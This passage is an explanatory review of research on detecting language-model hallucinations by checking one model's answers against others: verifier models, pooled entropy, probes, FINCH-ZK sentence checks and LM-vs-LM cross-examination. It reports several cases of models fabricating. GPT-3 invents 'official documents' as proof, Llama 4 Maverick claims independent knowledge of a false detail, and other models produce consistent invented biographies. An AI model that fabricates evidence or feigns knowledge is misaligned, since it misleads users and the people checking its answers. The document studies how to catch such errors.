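extra cost = p × (verifier's parameters ÷ target model's parameters)

With Llama 3 70B as the verifier, the largest gain in AUROC averaged about 0.10 on TriviaQA and on SQuAD, a set of general-knowledge questions, and 0.07 on Natural Questions. Keeping 95% of that gain required calling the verifier on 72% to 86.5% of questions, depending on the dataset, while keeping 70% required calling it on only 40% to 49%. For a target model with 7 billion parameters, calling the verifier on 72% of questions instead of all of them would reduce the extra computation from 10 times to 7.2 times that of the self-consistency check.

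Using a verifier that needs less compute may save more than having a good rule for when to call a more demanding one. Mixtral 8x7B did best when the compute budget was small, partly because it uses only 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters for each token. When the verifier was weaker than the target model, performance rose and then fell as the algorithm called it on more questions, so calling it on every question took more compute and was less accurate than calling it on only some.

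The algorithm also needs questions with known answers to set its thresholds. Xue and colleagues used 400, and the thresholds worked nearly as well on other questions from the same dataset. They did not test whether thresholds set on ordinary trivia would work on questions about nonexistent entities.

A more serious problem is that the algorithm accepts consistent answers without querying the verifier. If the target model always answers 1874 for Tindeskog's birth year, the self-distance is 0, so the algorithm accepts the fabrication whenever the lower threshold is above 0. With a lower threshold of 0.2, it would also accept Llama's answer of Elkie Brooks, even though the verifier contradicts that answer every time.

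Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, found that a second model helps most when the target model's own answers are consistent. They used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and sorted answers by how much the target model's samples varied. Among the most consistent third, wrong answers showed more disagreement with other models than right answers did. This difference was also clear among the most consistent 5%, and it shrank as the target model's answers became more varied.

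The two sets of results are compatible. Xue and colleagues showed that skipping some calls to the verifier preserves most of the average gain, and a few consistent errors may hardly affect that average. But a user worried about those errors would do better to skip the verifier only when the target model's answers instead vary so much that they are suspect anyway.

Hamidieh and colleagues also compared a pool of models with a single model, using ten answers per question in each case. The pool score used two answers from each of five models and measured the average distance between the target model's answers and those of the whole pool. The single-model score used ten answers from the target model. The pool raised average AUROC by 0.15 on HotpotQA but brought only small gains on some other tasks. It helped most on questions with one right answer. Good summaries of an article can differ a lot,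 so a difference between two of them is weak evidence of an error.

They also tested two commercial models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is still not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### Pooling the answers of a team

A checker can also treat all the models as equals. Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, collected 40 answers, split evenly across a team of models, grouped them by meaning and calculated the semantic entropy of the whole pool. The most common answer became the team's answer. If one model answers 1874 in all 20 of its samples and another answers 1861 in all 20, each has zero entropy alone, but the pool has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69.

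The experiment used teams drawn from 15 models with 6 to 141 billion parameters and tested them on 11 tasks, covering school mathematics, graduate-level science, common misconceptions and eight subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Each team was compared with its individual members, each of which generated all 40 answers alone. The table shows the average change in AUROC. "Strong" teams averaged at least 70 points on a separate set of tasks, and in "well-matched" teams the members' scores had a standard deviation of at most 5 points.

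| Teams | Number | Compared with best member | Compared with median member | Teams that beat best member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and well matched | 586 | +1.8% | +5.6% | 92% |
| Strong | 1,580 | +1.2% | +4.7% | 81% |
| Well matched | 928 | +0.9% | +5.4% | 68% |
| Random | 1,000 | −4.0% | +1.3% | 8% |

These are relative changes, so an increase of 1.8% would raise an AUROC of 0.80 to about 0.81. The comparison with the best member is demanding because users often don't know in advance which model is best for their questions. The 586 teams also share many members, so the 92% is weaker evidence than the same result from 586 independent tests would be.

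Adding a weaker model to a pool can make fabrications harder to detect, because the weaker model may disagree with right answers. Suppose a strong model gives the right year in all 20 of its samples, while a weak model spreads its 20 samples evenly over ten wrong years. The entropy of the pooled answers is 1.84, compared with 0.69 when two models each repeat a different fabricated year. A detector based on entropy would then rate the right answer as more likely to be fabricated than the fabrications.

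Pooling can still be useful when a team has a lower AUROC than its best member. Till and colleagues found that answers on which such a team nearly agreed were more likely to be right than answers on which a single model nearly agreed with itself. A user who accepts only the safest answers might therefore prefer the team. But if enough models share the same mistake, they can outvote one that knows a rare fact.

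The results also depend on the target model. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) compared 100 answers from a target model with a simpler signal, the share of two other models that gave the same answer as the target. On MMLU, this simpler signal predicted errors better for Mistral 7B (AUROC 0.820, compared with 0.699 for the 100 answers) and Llama 3 8B (0.813 compared with 0.759), but not for Phi-3-mini (0.801 compared with 0.809). For Qwen2.5 7B, two large models from other families predicted errors better than the 100 answers, but a typical pair was not significantly better.

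A team of models can cost less than a single model that gives the same number of answers. Ten answers from a strong model and ten from a much weaker one usually cost less than twenty from the strong one. According to Cambridge Consultants' research summary, *Teaming LLMs to detect and mitigate hallucinations* (2025), the benefits held for budgets of two to 40 answers. At the time, the researchers had not tried the method on the strongest models. Getting 40 answers from even a cheap team costs far more than asking one model once.

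### Errors that a model repeats every time

Pooling catches a self-consistent error only if other models do not repeat it. Tan and colleagues first tested how badly existing detectors handle such errors, then measured how often other models repeat them. They made two test sets, each drawn from both trivia and science exam questions. The wrong answers in one set were all self-consistent errors, and those in the other were all inconsistent. The target models had 7 to 14 billion parameters.

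Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the inconsistent errors, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the self-consistent ones. The low scores follow almost from the definition, because a wrong answer with zero entropy cannot have higher entropy than a right one. If a share u of the right answers also have zero entropy, the AUROC is u/2, or 0.46 when u is 92%. Values slightly above 0.5 are possible in practice, presumably because a new set of samples sometimes varies where the first set did not.

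Other detectors also got worse on self-consistent errors, which is more informative. Asking the target model whether its own answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.85 on inconsistent errors and 0.53 to 0.75 on self-consistent ones. Self-consistent errors also make up a larger share of all errors in larger models.

Training models to reason before they answer may have a similar effect. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that reasoning makes a model's errors more consistent. It also cites Ding's finding that even when more than 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the model was wrong 48% of the time on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

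Results for somewhat newer models are more mixed. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the US law school admission test and reports that when they missed a question, they typically gave the same wrong answer in all five samples. But GPT-5's first answers were wrong on about 28 of 1,037 questions, and a vote over five samples corrected 18 of them. Many of its first errors were therefore inconsistent across samples, and the consistent ones remained after the vote.

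When one model consistently gives the same wrong answer to a question, other models often do not share the error. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made such self-consistent errors.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't mean that Llama would expose the other 90.4%. On some of those questions, Llama may have given Qwen's wrong answer in most samples, though not all. The figure also comes from a single pair of models, and the verifier had five times as many parameters as the other model and presumably knew more.

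Surveys that count only questions both models get wrong find higher rates of matching errors, partly because they leave out questions one model gets right. If Llama answered 60 of every 100 of these questions correctly, the 9.6 errors it repeated would be 24% of the 40 it got wrong. The 9.6% and 24% rates both come from questions about real things, so neither gives the chance that two models invent the same birth year for Tindeskog.

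### Letting the verifier read the answer

A verifier can help check an answer without writing one of its own. Tan and colleagues gave the verifier the question and the target model's answer. A small neural network, called a probe, then scored the answer using the verifier's hidden states, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They trained the probe on answers already marked as right or wrong. A second probe used the target model's hidden states, and the final score was a weighted average of the two probes' scores.

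Adding the verifier's probe helped detect self-consistent errors. When Tan and colleagues trained the probes on one dataset and tested them on the other, the target model's probe alone had an average AUROC of 0.75 across four target models and both datasets. Adding the verifier's probe raised the average to 0.83. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, it raised the average from 0.81 to 0.86.

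They also tried four verifiers on science answers from Qwen2.5 7B, whose own probe had an AUROC of 0.825.

| Verifier | Same series as target model | AUROC of combined probes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | Yes | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | No | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Yes | 0.869 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 0.879 |

The verifier's size mattered more than its series. The two large verifiers were 0.033 and 0.034 better than the small ones from the same series, while changing the series added about 0.01 at either size. A larger verifier from another series was best, but these results come from one target model and one dataset.

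The probe needs only one pass through the verifier, whereas methods that compare answers often require generating ten or more new answers. But the probe also requires labelled training data and access to the verifier's hidden states, which providers of commercial models usually don't share. Access to the target model's hidden states may be less important. With Qwen2.5 72B as the verifier, the best weighting gave the target model's probe zero weight.

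Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, removed the need for training. Their measure, cross-model perplexity, shows how improbable the verifier finds the words of the answer:

CMP = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln p)

Here T is the number of word-pieces in the answer, p is the probability the verifier assigns to each piece, given the question and the earlier pieces, and the sum is over all pieces. For simplicity, the examples below treat a year as a single piece. If the verifier assigns a probability of 0.9 to Grieg's birth year, 1843, that answer has a perplexity of 1/0.9, or about 1.1. If it spreads its probability evenly over 40 years for Tindeskog, including 1874, the answer 1874 has a perplexity of 40.

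If the verifier has never learned an obscure composer's birth year, the right year will also have a perplexity of 40. High perplexity on such a question means only that the verifier cannot confirm the answer.

Gorbett and Jana compared this measure with two checks that need more computation, using small models with at most 8 billion parameters. The table gives average AUROCs for pairs in which the verifier's accuracy was more than 5 percentage points higher than the target model's. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

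| Check | MMLU | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier reads the answer (CMP) | 0.749 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Verifier answers the question too | 0.756 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
| Semantic entropy of ten answers from the target model | 0.611 | 0.804 | 0.728 |

Reading the answer worked almost as well as writing a new one on multiple-choice questions, but much worse on mathematics. On TriviaQA, the closest of the three to questions about Tindeskog, the target model's own repeated answers gave the best signal by a small margin. A single answer from a verifier therefore can't always replace repetition, although it takes much less computation than ten new answers. Asking the verifier whether the answer was correct did little better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.60.

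Cross-model perplexity also needs a verifier with knowledge that the target model lacks. On trivia, its average AUROC was 0.78 when the verifier was much more accurate than the target model, and 0.59 when the two were closer. The AUROC fell to 0.42 with Mistral 7B as the target model and Qwen2.5 7B as the verifier, two models that differed in accuracy by only one percentage point. The entropy of Mistral's own word choices had an AUROC of 0.85 on the same answers. On MMLU, however, the gap in accuracy made no clear difference.

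This result is compatible with Xue and colleagues' finding that weaker verifiers can help, because they added the verifier's evidence to the target model's self-consistency, whereas Gorbett and Jana used the verifier's evidence alone. A weak verifier may know a few facts that the target model lacks without being a reliable judge of all of that model's answers.

### Newer models and nonexistent entities

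*PROVE* (2026) tested a method for finding false answers to questions about medical images. The method's AUROC was 0.821 with GPT-5.4 as the verifier and 0.726 when each model checked its own answers. Part of this gain may come from GPT-5.4's ability, since it was the best verifier overall. But every model was worst at checking its own answers, so using a different model as the verifier seems to help too.

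Several models can agree on a wrong answer. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families unanimously gave an answer marked wrong on 6 of 198 GPQA questions, and on none of 530 mathematics problems. Two of the six answers were right, but in a format that the grading program did not recognise. In another case, all four models made the same assumption and gave an energy per mole where the answer key gave it per gram.

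These newer tests also use questions that have answers. Tan and colleagues removed refusals from their data, and most of Till and colleagues' tasks were multiple choice, with a right answer always among the options. A test with questions about nonexistent entities would have to count abstention as correct and record what the verifier does when the target model fabricates an answer.

*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026), the nearest recent experiment, used invented words but did not compare answers from different models. It asked models questions that depended on a word's meaning without defining the word. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, disagreement across ten samples had an AUROC of about 0.62 over all the synthetic questions, which also included ordinary words, some with new meanings. Disagreement among the model's own answers was therefore only a weak warning on these questions, which leaves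 considerable room for a verifier to do better.

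## Checking long answers sentence by sentence against other models

A reader given a single verdict on a whole biography can't tell which details to doubt. Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025), in *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*, give the example of a chatbot's eleven-sentence biography of the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. One sentence correctly states that he was born in New York City in 1941 and received his doctorate in 1972, but names the university as Berkeley instead of Brandeis. Their system flagged none of the other ten sentences.

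Another model's biography is also harder to use as a check than a short answer, because it may leave out the detail being checked. In *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three models write encyclopedia pages from memory. All three pages on the Association for Computational Linguistics gave 1962 as its founding year, but their sections and fact box entries differed. If one page gives the location of the headquarters and another doesn't mention it, the second page neither confirms nor contradicts the first.

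Checkers therefore split the answer into pieces and look for each piece in other texts. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) compares each sentence with further answers from the same model, while *CrossCheckGPT* (2024) compares it with passages from several other models. Goel and colleagues at Amazon Web Services built a more elaborate system, FINCH-ZK.

### How FINCH-ZK scores a sentence

Suppose the target model has written a biography of Tindeskog. FINCH-ZK first prepares seven versions of the request. One is the original, one adds "Let's think step by step", and one asks for at least 1,000 words. A language model writes the other four by rephrasing the request, adding context before it, adding questions after it, or breaking it into smaller questions.

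The system then collects ten new biographies, cycling through the seven versions and four models: Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. A program splits the original biography into sentences, and a judge model, Claude 3 Haiku by default, compares each sentence with each new biography. An eleven-sentence biography needs 110 comparisons.

The judge marks a sentence as contradictory if the new biography directly contradicts it, neutral if the new biography has too little on the subject, and accurate otherwise. These verdicts have scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. The sentence's score is a weighted average:

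score = Σ w × s ÷ Σ w

Here s is the score of each verdict and w is its weight, which is 4 for a contradiction, 2 for an accurate verdict and 1 for a neutral one.

For example, suppose a response says "Tindeskog was born in 1874". Of five samples, two give other years, one gives 1874, and two don't mention his birth. A plain average of the verdicts would be (1 + 1 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 5 = 0.60. The weighted average is (4 + 4 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.5) ÷ (4 + 4 + 2 + 1 + 1) = 9/12, or 0.75. FINCH-ZK flags a sentence as contradicted if its score is at least 0.67, so it flags this one only because of the weights. When none of the ten verdicts is neutral, the system flags the sentence if more samples contradict it than support it.

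FINCH-ZK labels a whole answer non-factual if it flags one sentence. Averaging the sentence scores instead would hide isolated errors. The Lamport biography, for example, names the wrong university but has an average score of only 0.10. But the one-sentence rule is more likely to reject a correct answer the longer the answer is. If the system wrongly flagged 5% of correct sentences, independently of one another, it would reject an entirely correct eleven-sentence biography 43% of the time.

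### When the other models are silent

If none of the five samples mentions Tindeskog's birth, every verdict is neutral and the score is 0.5. FINCH-ZK then labels the sentence neutral, and the invented year doesn't count against the answer. One contradiction and four neutral verdicts give (4 + 2) ÷ 8 = 0.75, which is above the threshold. But with the default ten samples, one contradiction and nine neutral verdicts give 0.65, just below it.

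The judge's instructions don't cover replies that decline to answer. The judge would probably mark "I don't know this composer" as neutral towards a sentence about his birth year, and five such replies would give that sentence a score of 0.5. "There was no such composer" arguably contradicts every sentence of the biography, so five replies like that would give a score of 1. Neutral sentences go to the correction step, where a model rewrites doubtful sentences, but they don't affect FINCH-ZK's verdict on the answer.

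*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared three other ways to treat silence. The table applies simplified versions of them to the birth-year sentence. A higher score means the sentence is more suspect.

| Treatment of a silent sample | Two contradict, one supports, two are silent | All five are silent |
|---|---|---|
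| Counts as missing support | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Ignored | 0.67 | No score |
| Counts as no objection | 0.40 | 0 |
| FINCH-ZK's weighted average | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Counting silence as missing support worked best for all five models tested, both on biographies and on questions about science and geography. For biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, it had an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.77 for ignoring silence and 0.72 for counting it as no objection. But the samples all came from the model that wrote the original answer. A model that leaves a detail out of most of its own biographies may have learned it poorly, whereas a different model that leaves it out may just have covered other things.

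Penalising claims that are neither supported nor contradicted also risks flagging true details about obscure subjects. Saeed and Razniewski checked some of GPT-5-mini's claims against Wikipedia and selected websites. For a random sample of subjects, these sources supported 68.4% of claims, contradicted 1.2% and left 30.5% unresolved. Of ten claims on one page about a computational linguistics conference, Wikipedia supported four and left six unresolved, but the websites supported five of those six.

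Checking individual claims also helps when a sample supports only part of a sentence. If a sample confirms Lamport's birthplace but doesn't mention his doctorate, no single verdict fits the sentence that contains both. Bouchard and colleagues found that claims were easier to score than sentences. On biographies, the best AUROC for each model was 0.73 to 0.80 for claims and at most 0.72 for sentences. Each sentence contained about five claims, so checking claims requires many more comparisons. Using more than five samples brought almost no further improvement.

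Pieces can also be too small for some methods. When Bouchard and colleagues turned each claim into a question and sampled new answers, as Farquhar and colleagues do, AUROC on biographies was only 0.62 to 0.65. For example, the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor became the question "What was her profession?" She is also a comedian and writer, so different answers don't indicate an error.

### How much of the gain comes from other models

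Goel and colleagues tested FINCH-ZK on FELM, a set of 847 questions with answers from ChatGPT. Human annotators had marked each of the answers' 4,425 segments as correct or incorrect. The figures in the table are percentages.

| Method | F1, sentences | Precision, whole answers | Recall, whole answers | F1, whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as judge, no references | 35.4 | 62.4 | 39.4 | 48.3 |
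| GPT-4 as judge, with retrieved references | 48.3 | 64.3 | 51.1 | 56.9 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 46.8 | 73.7 | 53.5 | 62.0 |
| FINCH-ZK | 49.2 | 83.8 | 53.2 | 65.1 |

FINCH-ZK did better than SelfCheckGPT on whole answers because it raised fewer false alarms, not because it caught more errors. Both missed nearly half of the answers that contained an error. FINCH-ZK's precision on single sentences was 45.8%, so more than half of the sentences it flagged were correct.

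To find out which parts of the system mattered, Goel and colleagues changed them one at a time.

| Version of FINCH-ZK | F1, sentences | F1, whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 49.2 | 65.1 |
| All samples from Claude 4 Sonnet | 48.5 | 62.0 |
| Five samples instead of ten | 50.0 | 66.7 |
| Weaker models added to the mix | 50.9 | 64.7 |
| Stronger model added to the mix | 50.7 | 64.0 |
| Judge rates the answer as one unit | – | 46.5 |
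| Judge rates all sentences in one call | 49.1 | 71.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout as judge | 53.3 | 76.3 |

Without the other models, FINCH-ZK has the same F1 on whole answers as SelfCheckGPT (62.0), so the mix of models appears to account for the entire 3.1-point gain. On sentences, the mix accounts for only 0.7 points of the 2.4-point gain. Most of the rest probably comes from varying the prompt, since both methods used ten samples and Goel and colleagues gave SelfCheckGPT comparable engineering improvements.

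Mixing models may help more on whole answers because it mainly prevents false alarms, and one false alarm is enough to flag a whole answer. But the gains are small, since using five samples instead of ten raised F1 on whole answers by 1.6 points, about half the gain from mixing models.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of using a different model. ChatGPT wrote the FELM answers, but Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the samples for SelfCheckGPT and the single-model version of FINCH-ZK, so both methods already checked one model's answers against another's. The 3.1 points measure the benefit of using four models instead of one. The benefit of replacing ChatGPT's own samples with Claude's remains unknown.

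The choice of judge mattered much more. Replacing Claude 3 Haiku with Llama 4 Scout as the judge raised F1 on whole answers by 11.2 points. Recall rose from 53.2% to 80.5%, while precision fell from 83.8% to 72.5%. Haiku may have missed contradictions that were already in the samples. Llama may also have used facts from its training, since the judge sees the question and the full answer. Goel and colleagues tested removing the other models only with Haiku as judge, so mixing models might help more or less with a better judge.

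Splitting the answer mattered too. When Haiku rated each answer as one unit, it caught only 31.6% of the answers with errors.

The method is expensive. On graduate-level science questions, checking an answer with ten samples cost about 35 cents, or 36 times as much as writing it. With three samples and a judge that rated all the sentences together, checking cost 8 times as much as writing the answer.

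### Invented details in one researcher's biography

Nearly half of the FELM questions are mathematics or reasoning problems, so the results may not carry over to biographies. *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) is a more direct test. Monperrus, a software researcher who is not widely known, asked models for a biography of himself and checked the replies against his own knowledge. He lists results for 33 models, queried between April 2025 and February 2026.

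Thirteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, made no errors. Some may have avoided errors by giving few details, and GPT-5-nano, one of the thirteen, wrote the shortest reply. Gemini 3 Pro made four errors and Grok 4 made nine. Some invented details appeared in more than one model's reply.

| Detail | Truth | What the mistaken models wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 1981 | 1978 (two models) |
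| Year of doctorate | 2008 | 2007 (three models), 2009 (two models) |
| European Research Council award | None | Has one (three models) |
| Subject of doctoral thesis | Model-driven software engineering | Four models, four different subjects |
| Name of research group | Not any of the names given | Five models, five different names |

The models often agreed on details with few plausible values but differed on details with many. Five models gave the wrong year for his doctorate, and four of the ten pairs among them agree. All five were off by one year, so they may have known roughly when he finished. Some of the matches were between related models, since OpenAI made both models that gave 1978 and both that gave 2009. But 2007 came from two Gemini models and a Qwen model, and the award came from two Grok models and an OpenAI model.

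FINCH-ZK can miss an error when some samples repeat it and others leave out the fact. Suppose it checks a sentence that gives the year as 2007, when the correct year is 2008. Of five samples, two repeat 2007, one gives 2009, and two give 2008. The score is 12/16 = 0.75, so the system flags the sentence. If the two correct samples had left out the year, the score would be 5/10 = 0.50 and the system would not flag it.

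These results come from one reply per model about one man, so they don't give a general rate of matching errors. Monperrus is also a real person, and models' answers may differ more when there is no true date for them to be close to.

Monperrus also tested judges on an easier task than FINCH-ZK's. He gave each judge a list of known false statements about himself and asked which ones appeared in a biography. F1 scores ranged from 0.29 for GPT-4o mini to 0.93 for Gemini 3 Pro, so a weak judge can fail even when it is told which errors to look for.

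### Asking another model to review the text

A model that reads the answer can check details that its own biography would have left out. *CrossCheckGPT* includes a variant that asks other models to spot errors in each sentence. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had newer models review ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all written by Claude Opus 4.6 and each containing five planted errors.

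Claude reviewed its own work in a new session with an F1 of 28.6%. GPT-5.4, given the same instructions, had an F1 of 32.1%, but the difference was not significant. Claude did best on code, but on tutorials its F1 scores were 17% to 25%, compared with 30% to 42% for GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models.

One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 found nearly as many as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer than Claude rather than from combining different models.

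Reviewers from other developers also raised 1,995 false alarms. A keyword count found 136 in which the reviewer called a real feature or tool nonexistent, perhaps because its training data didn't cover it. A checker that treats "this does not exist" as a contradiction would catch the Tindeskog biography if another model gave that reply, but it would also reject some true statements about things the other model never learned about.

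## Experiments in which one model cross-examines another

A model that reviews a finished biography can use only the details on the page. An examiner can also question the model that wrote it, and each new answer is another chance to expose a false claim through a contradiction. Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, took this idea from the courtroom, where lawyers question witnesses to draw out contradictions. They tested it on GPT-3, ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and LLaMA 7B. These models are long out of date, so how the method succeeded and failed matters more than its exact scores.

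### How an examination works

A program gives the examiner a claim, asks it for questions, and passes them to the examinee one at a time. The program then shows the examiner the answers and asks whether it has any follow-up questions. This repeats until the examiner has none or the exchange reaches five turns. The examiner must then rule the claim correct or incorrect, and neither model can look anything up at any stage.

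In one example, the examinee claimed that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. The examiner's questions included who the Greek god of marriage was, who Zeus's wife was and whether Hera had any connection with marriage. This time the examinee named Hymenaeus as the god of marriage and described Hera as the goddess of marriage, childbirth and family. The examiner asked for more about Hymenaeus and then ruled the claim incorrect.

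The error became apparent as soon as the examiner repeated the original question, so rephrasing alone, as in SAC3, might have caught it. The error is also rather mild, because the verdict depends on the difference between a god and a goddess.

The two examiner models were given different instructions. GPT-3 was told to imagine it was trying to prove the claim wrong, while ChatGPT was told to gather background information to verify the claim and keep asking questions for as long as it was unsure. ChatGPT generally did better, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the model and how much from its instructions.

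The claims came from answers to 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, Natural Questions, LAMA, and PopQA. LAMA consists of simple facts with a blank to fill in, and PopQA includes many questions about little-known subjects. ChatGPT and GPT-3 each examined their own claims, and ChatGPT also examined LLaMA's. When one model plays both roles, the examiner has no knowledge that the examinee lacks, so any improvement has to come from the questioning.

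### How well examiners caught errors

The table gives F1 scores for detecting false claims. Cohen and colleagues examined each claim three times and rejected it if at least two examinations went against it. The rows for rejecting every claim are calculated from how often each examinee was wrong.

| Method | LAMA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT examines itself | 80.8 | 82.6 | 79.1 | 85.4 |
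| Best simpler check on ChatGPT | 50.7 | 56.2 | 61.6 | 65.2 |
| Rejecting every ChatGPT claim | 32.1 | 37.1 | 63.7 | 70.5 |
| GPT-3 examines itself | 79.3 | 77.2 | 78.0 | 76.4 |
| Rejecting every GPT-3 claim | 33.6 | 41.0 | 66.6 | 71.9 |
| ChatGPT examines LLaMA | 78.1 | 78.5 | 78.7 | 82.5 |
| Rejecting every LLaMA claim | 63.1 | 68.1 | 79.7 | 85.8 |

The best simpler check on ChatGPT was to instruct it to reply "I don't know" when unsure. Other checks involved asking the model whether it was sure of its claim, or using the probabilities it assigned to its own words. Cross-examination beat the best of these checks by 10 to 30 points in every pairing and every set.

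Cross-examination led partly because the simpler checks were weak. On PopQA, 54% of ChatGPT's claims were false, and rejecting every claim would have had a higher F1 than any of the simpler checks. For LLaMA's claims, rejecting everything would also have had a higher F1 than cross-examination on the two harder sets.

F1 doesn't count the true claims that a method correctly accepts, so a method that rejects every claim can still score well. When ChatGPT examined itself on PopQA, it caught 84% of false claims and wrongly rejected 15% of true ones. Of the claims it accepted, 18% were false, down from 54% before the examination.

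ChatGPT may have rejected some of LLaMA's claims because it could answer the questions correctly itself, regardless of what LLaMA said under questioning. ChatGPT answered 77% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with LLaMA's 48%. None of the simpler checks had ChatGPT judge LLaMA's claims without questioning LLaMA first, so the experiment doesn't show how much the questioning added.

In 9% to 15% of examinations, depending on the pairing, the examiner reached no verdict on the claim. Cohen and colleagues counted these as rejections. The share was highest when ChatGPT examined itself. That pairing rejected about a third of all claims, so something like two-fifths of its rejections came from examinations without a verdict. Distrusting a claim that the examiner can't settle is sensible, but such a rejection doesn't mean the examiner found a contradiction.

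The benefit of follow-up questions is also uncertain. With GPT-3 in both roles, F1 on Natural Questions was 68.3 without follow-ups, 68.5 with follow-ups in a single examination, and 78.0 with follow-ups and a vote over three examinations. The three examinations differed because the follow-up questions varied, so the version without follow-ups was probably a single examination. If so, follow-ups added only 0.2 points on Natural Questions and 0.4 to 3.9 on the other sets, and most of the gain came from voting.

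In a separate test, Cohen and colleagues told ChatGPT and GPT-3 to give wrong answers on purpose and then cross-examined the claims. With three examinations per claim, ChatGPT rejected 87% to 99% of them, depending on the question set, and GPT-3 rejected 76% to 99%. ChatGPT had caught only 76% to 84% of its own unintentional errors.

Deliberate falsehoods are probably easier to catch because a model told to give a false answer often has the correct information and gives it when questioned. Some of the falsehoods were also absurd, such as the claim that Fontenay, a place in France, is in Antarctica. The test contained no true claims, so an examiner that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

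### Questions that expose errors

Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations, half of which had ended in a wrong verdict, to see what the examiners asked. In about 60% of them, the examiner rephrased the claim as a question. Examiners also used three other strategies that went beyond rephrasing.

Some questions tested something that must be true if the claim is. Given the claim that Ben Affleck directed *The Town*, the examiner asked whether he was known for directing any films. Such questions appeared in 87.5% of the examinations in which ChatGPT correctly detected a false claim, and in 70% of those in which GPT-3 did.

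The examiner could also break a claim into parts. To check a claim that Edmund was the second-oldest Pevensie child in C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, the examiner asked for the children's birth order and ages, and then who came second. ChatGPT broke claims into parts in about 75% of all its examinations and 70% of its correct detections. Since this method was no more common when ChatGPT caught an error than in general, the figures can't show that this method exposed the errors.

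Asking about an implication is useful only when the answer would probably be different if the claim were false. Affleck has directed several films, so the examinee would say yes to the question about them even if someone else had directed *The Town*. The earlier question about Tindeskog's age on entering the conservatory is a better test. The examiner should ask for the age without suggesting one, or the examinee may just agree.

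Examiners asked for evidence in about 30% of examinations. A model can invent evidence as easily as anything else, so this is a much better test if someone then looks for the evidence. In one examination, GPT-3 had correctly claimed that Cristiano Ronaldo joined Manchester United in 2003. Under questioning, it answered that he had joined Sporting CP that year. When the examiner asked for proof, GPT-3 replied that the club had released official documents, and the examiner rejected the true claim.

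### False answers that fit together

The examinee gave further false answers in about 80% of the cases where the examiners accepted a false claim, compared with about half of the cases where they caught it. Cohen and colleagues suggest that in the accepted cases the model may have held a large set of mutually consistent false facts, which left no contradiction to find. These percentages are rough because they come from a few dozen failed examinations at most.

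One of these failures concerned the claim that an octahedron has eight corners, when it has six. The examinee said that an octahedron had eight triangular faces and 12 edges, and that three edges met at each corner. These answers partly fit together, because eight corners with three edges each make 24 edge-ends, and two ends per edge gives 12 edges.

But the examinee's answers were inconsistent. For any solid of this kind, Euler's formula requires that the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, equals 2. The examinee's numbers give 8 − 12 + 8 = 4. The examiner missed this and ruled the claim correct. Some acceptances that seem to result from coherent falsehoods may therefore have happened because the examiner didn't check the answers closely enough.

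An examiner has no rule like Euler's formula to check a biography against. If the examinee invents dates for Tindeskog that are consistent with each other, the examiner can check the arithmetic and find nothing wrong. Each new prompt also includes the examinee's earlier answers, which helps it stay consistent.

Asking each question in a fresh session would remove that help. The dates would then agree only if the examinee tended to produce the same ones. This might catch an examinee whose invented dates vary, but not one that gives 1874 every time and derives other dates from it.

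Models can produce long, consistent fabrications. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) compared model-written autobiography with the documented record of the person's life. It found unsupported scenes in 96.7% of the days described and called the entries coherent and confident.

A model may also invent facts to support a detail that someone else supplied. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) describes a test in which Llama 4 Maverick was told, falsely, that The Hague is in Douglas County. It replied that there was indeed a village called The Hague in Douglas County, Nebraska. In about 15% of the 363 replies in which Llama went along with a false detail (about 9% after a correction), it claimed to know the detail independently. Llama did this much more often than the other models.

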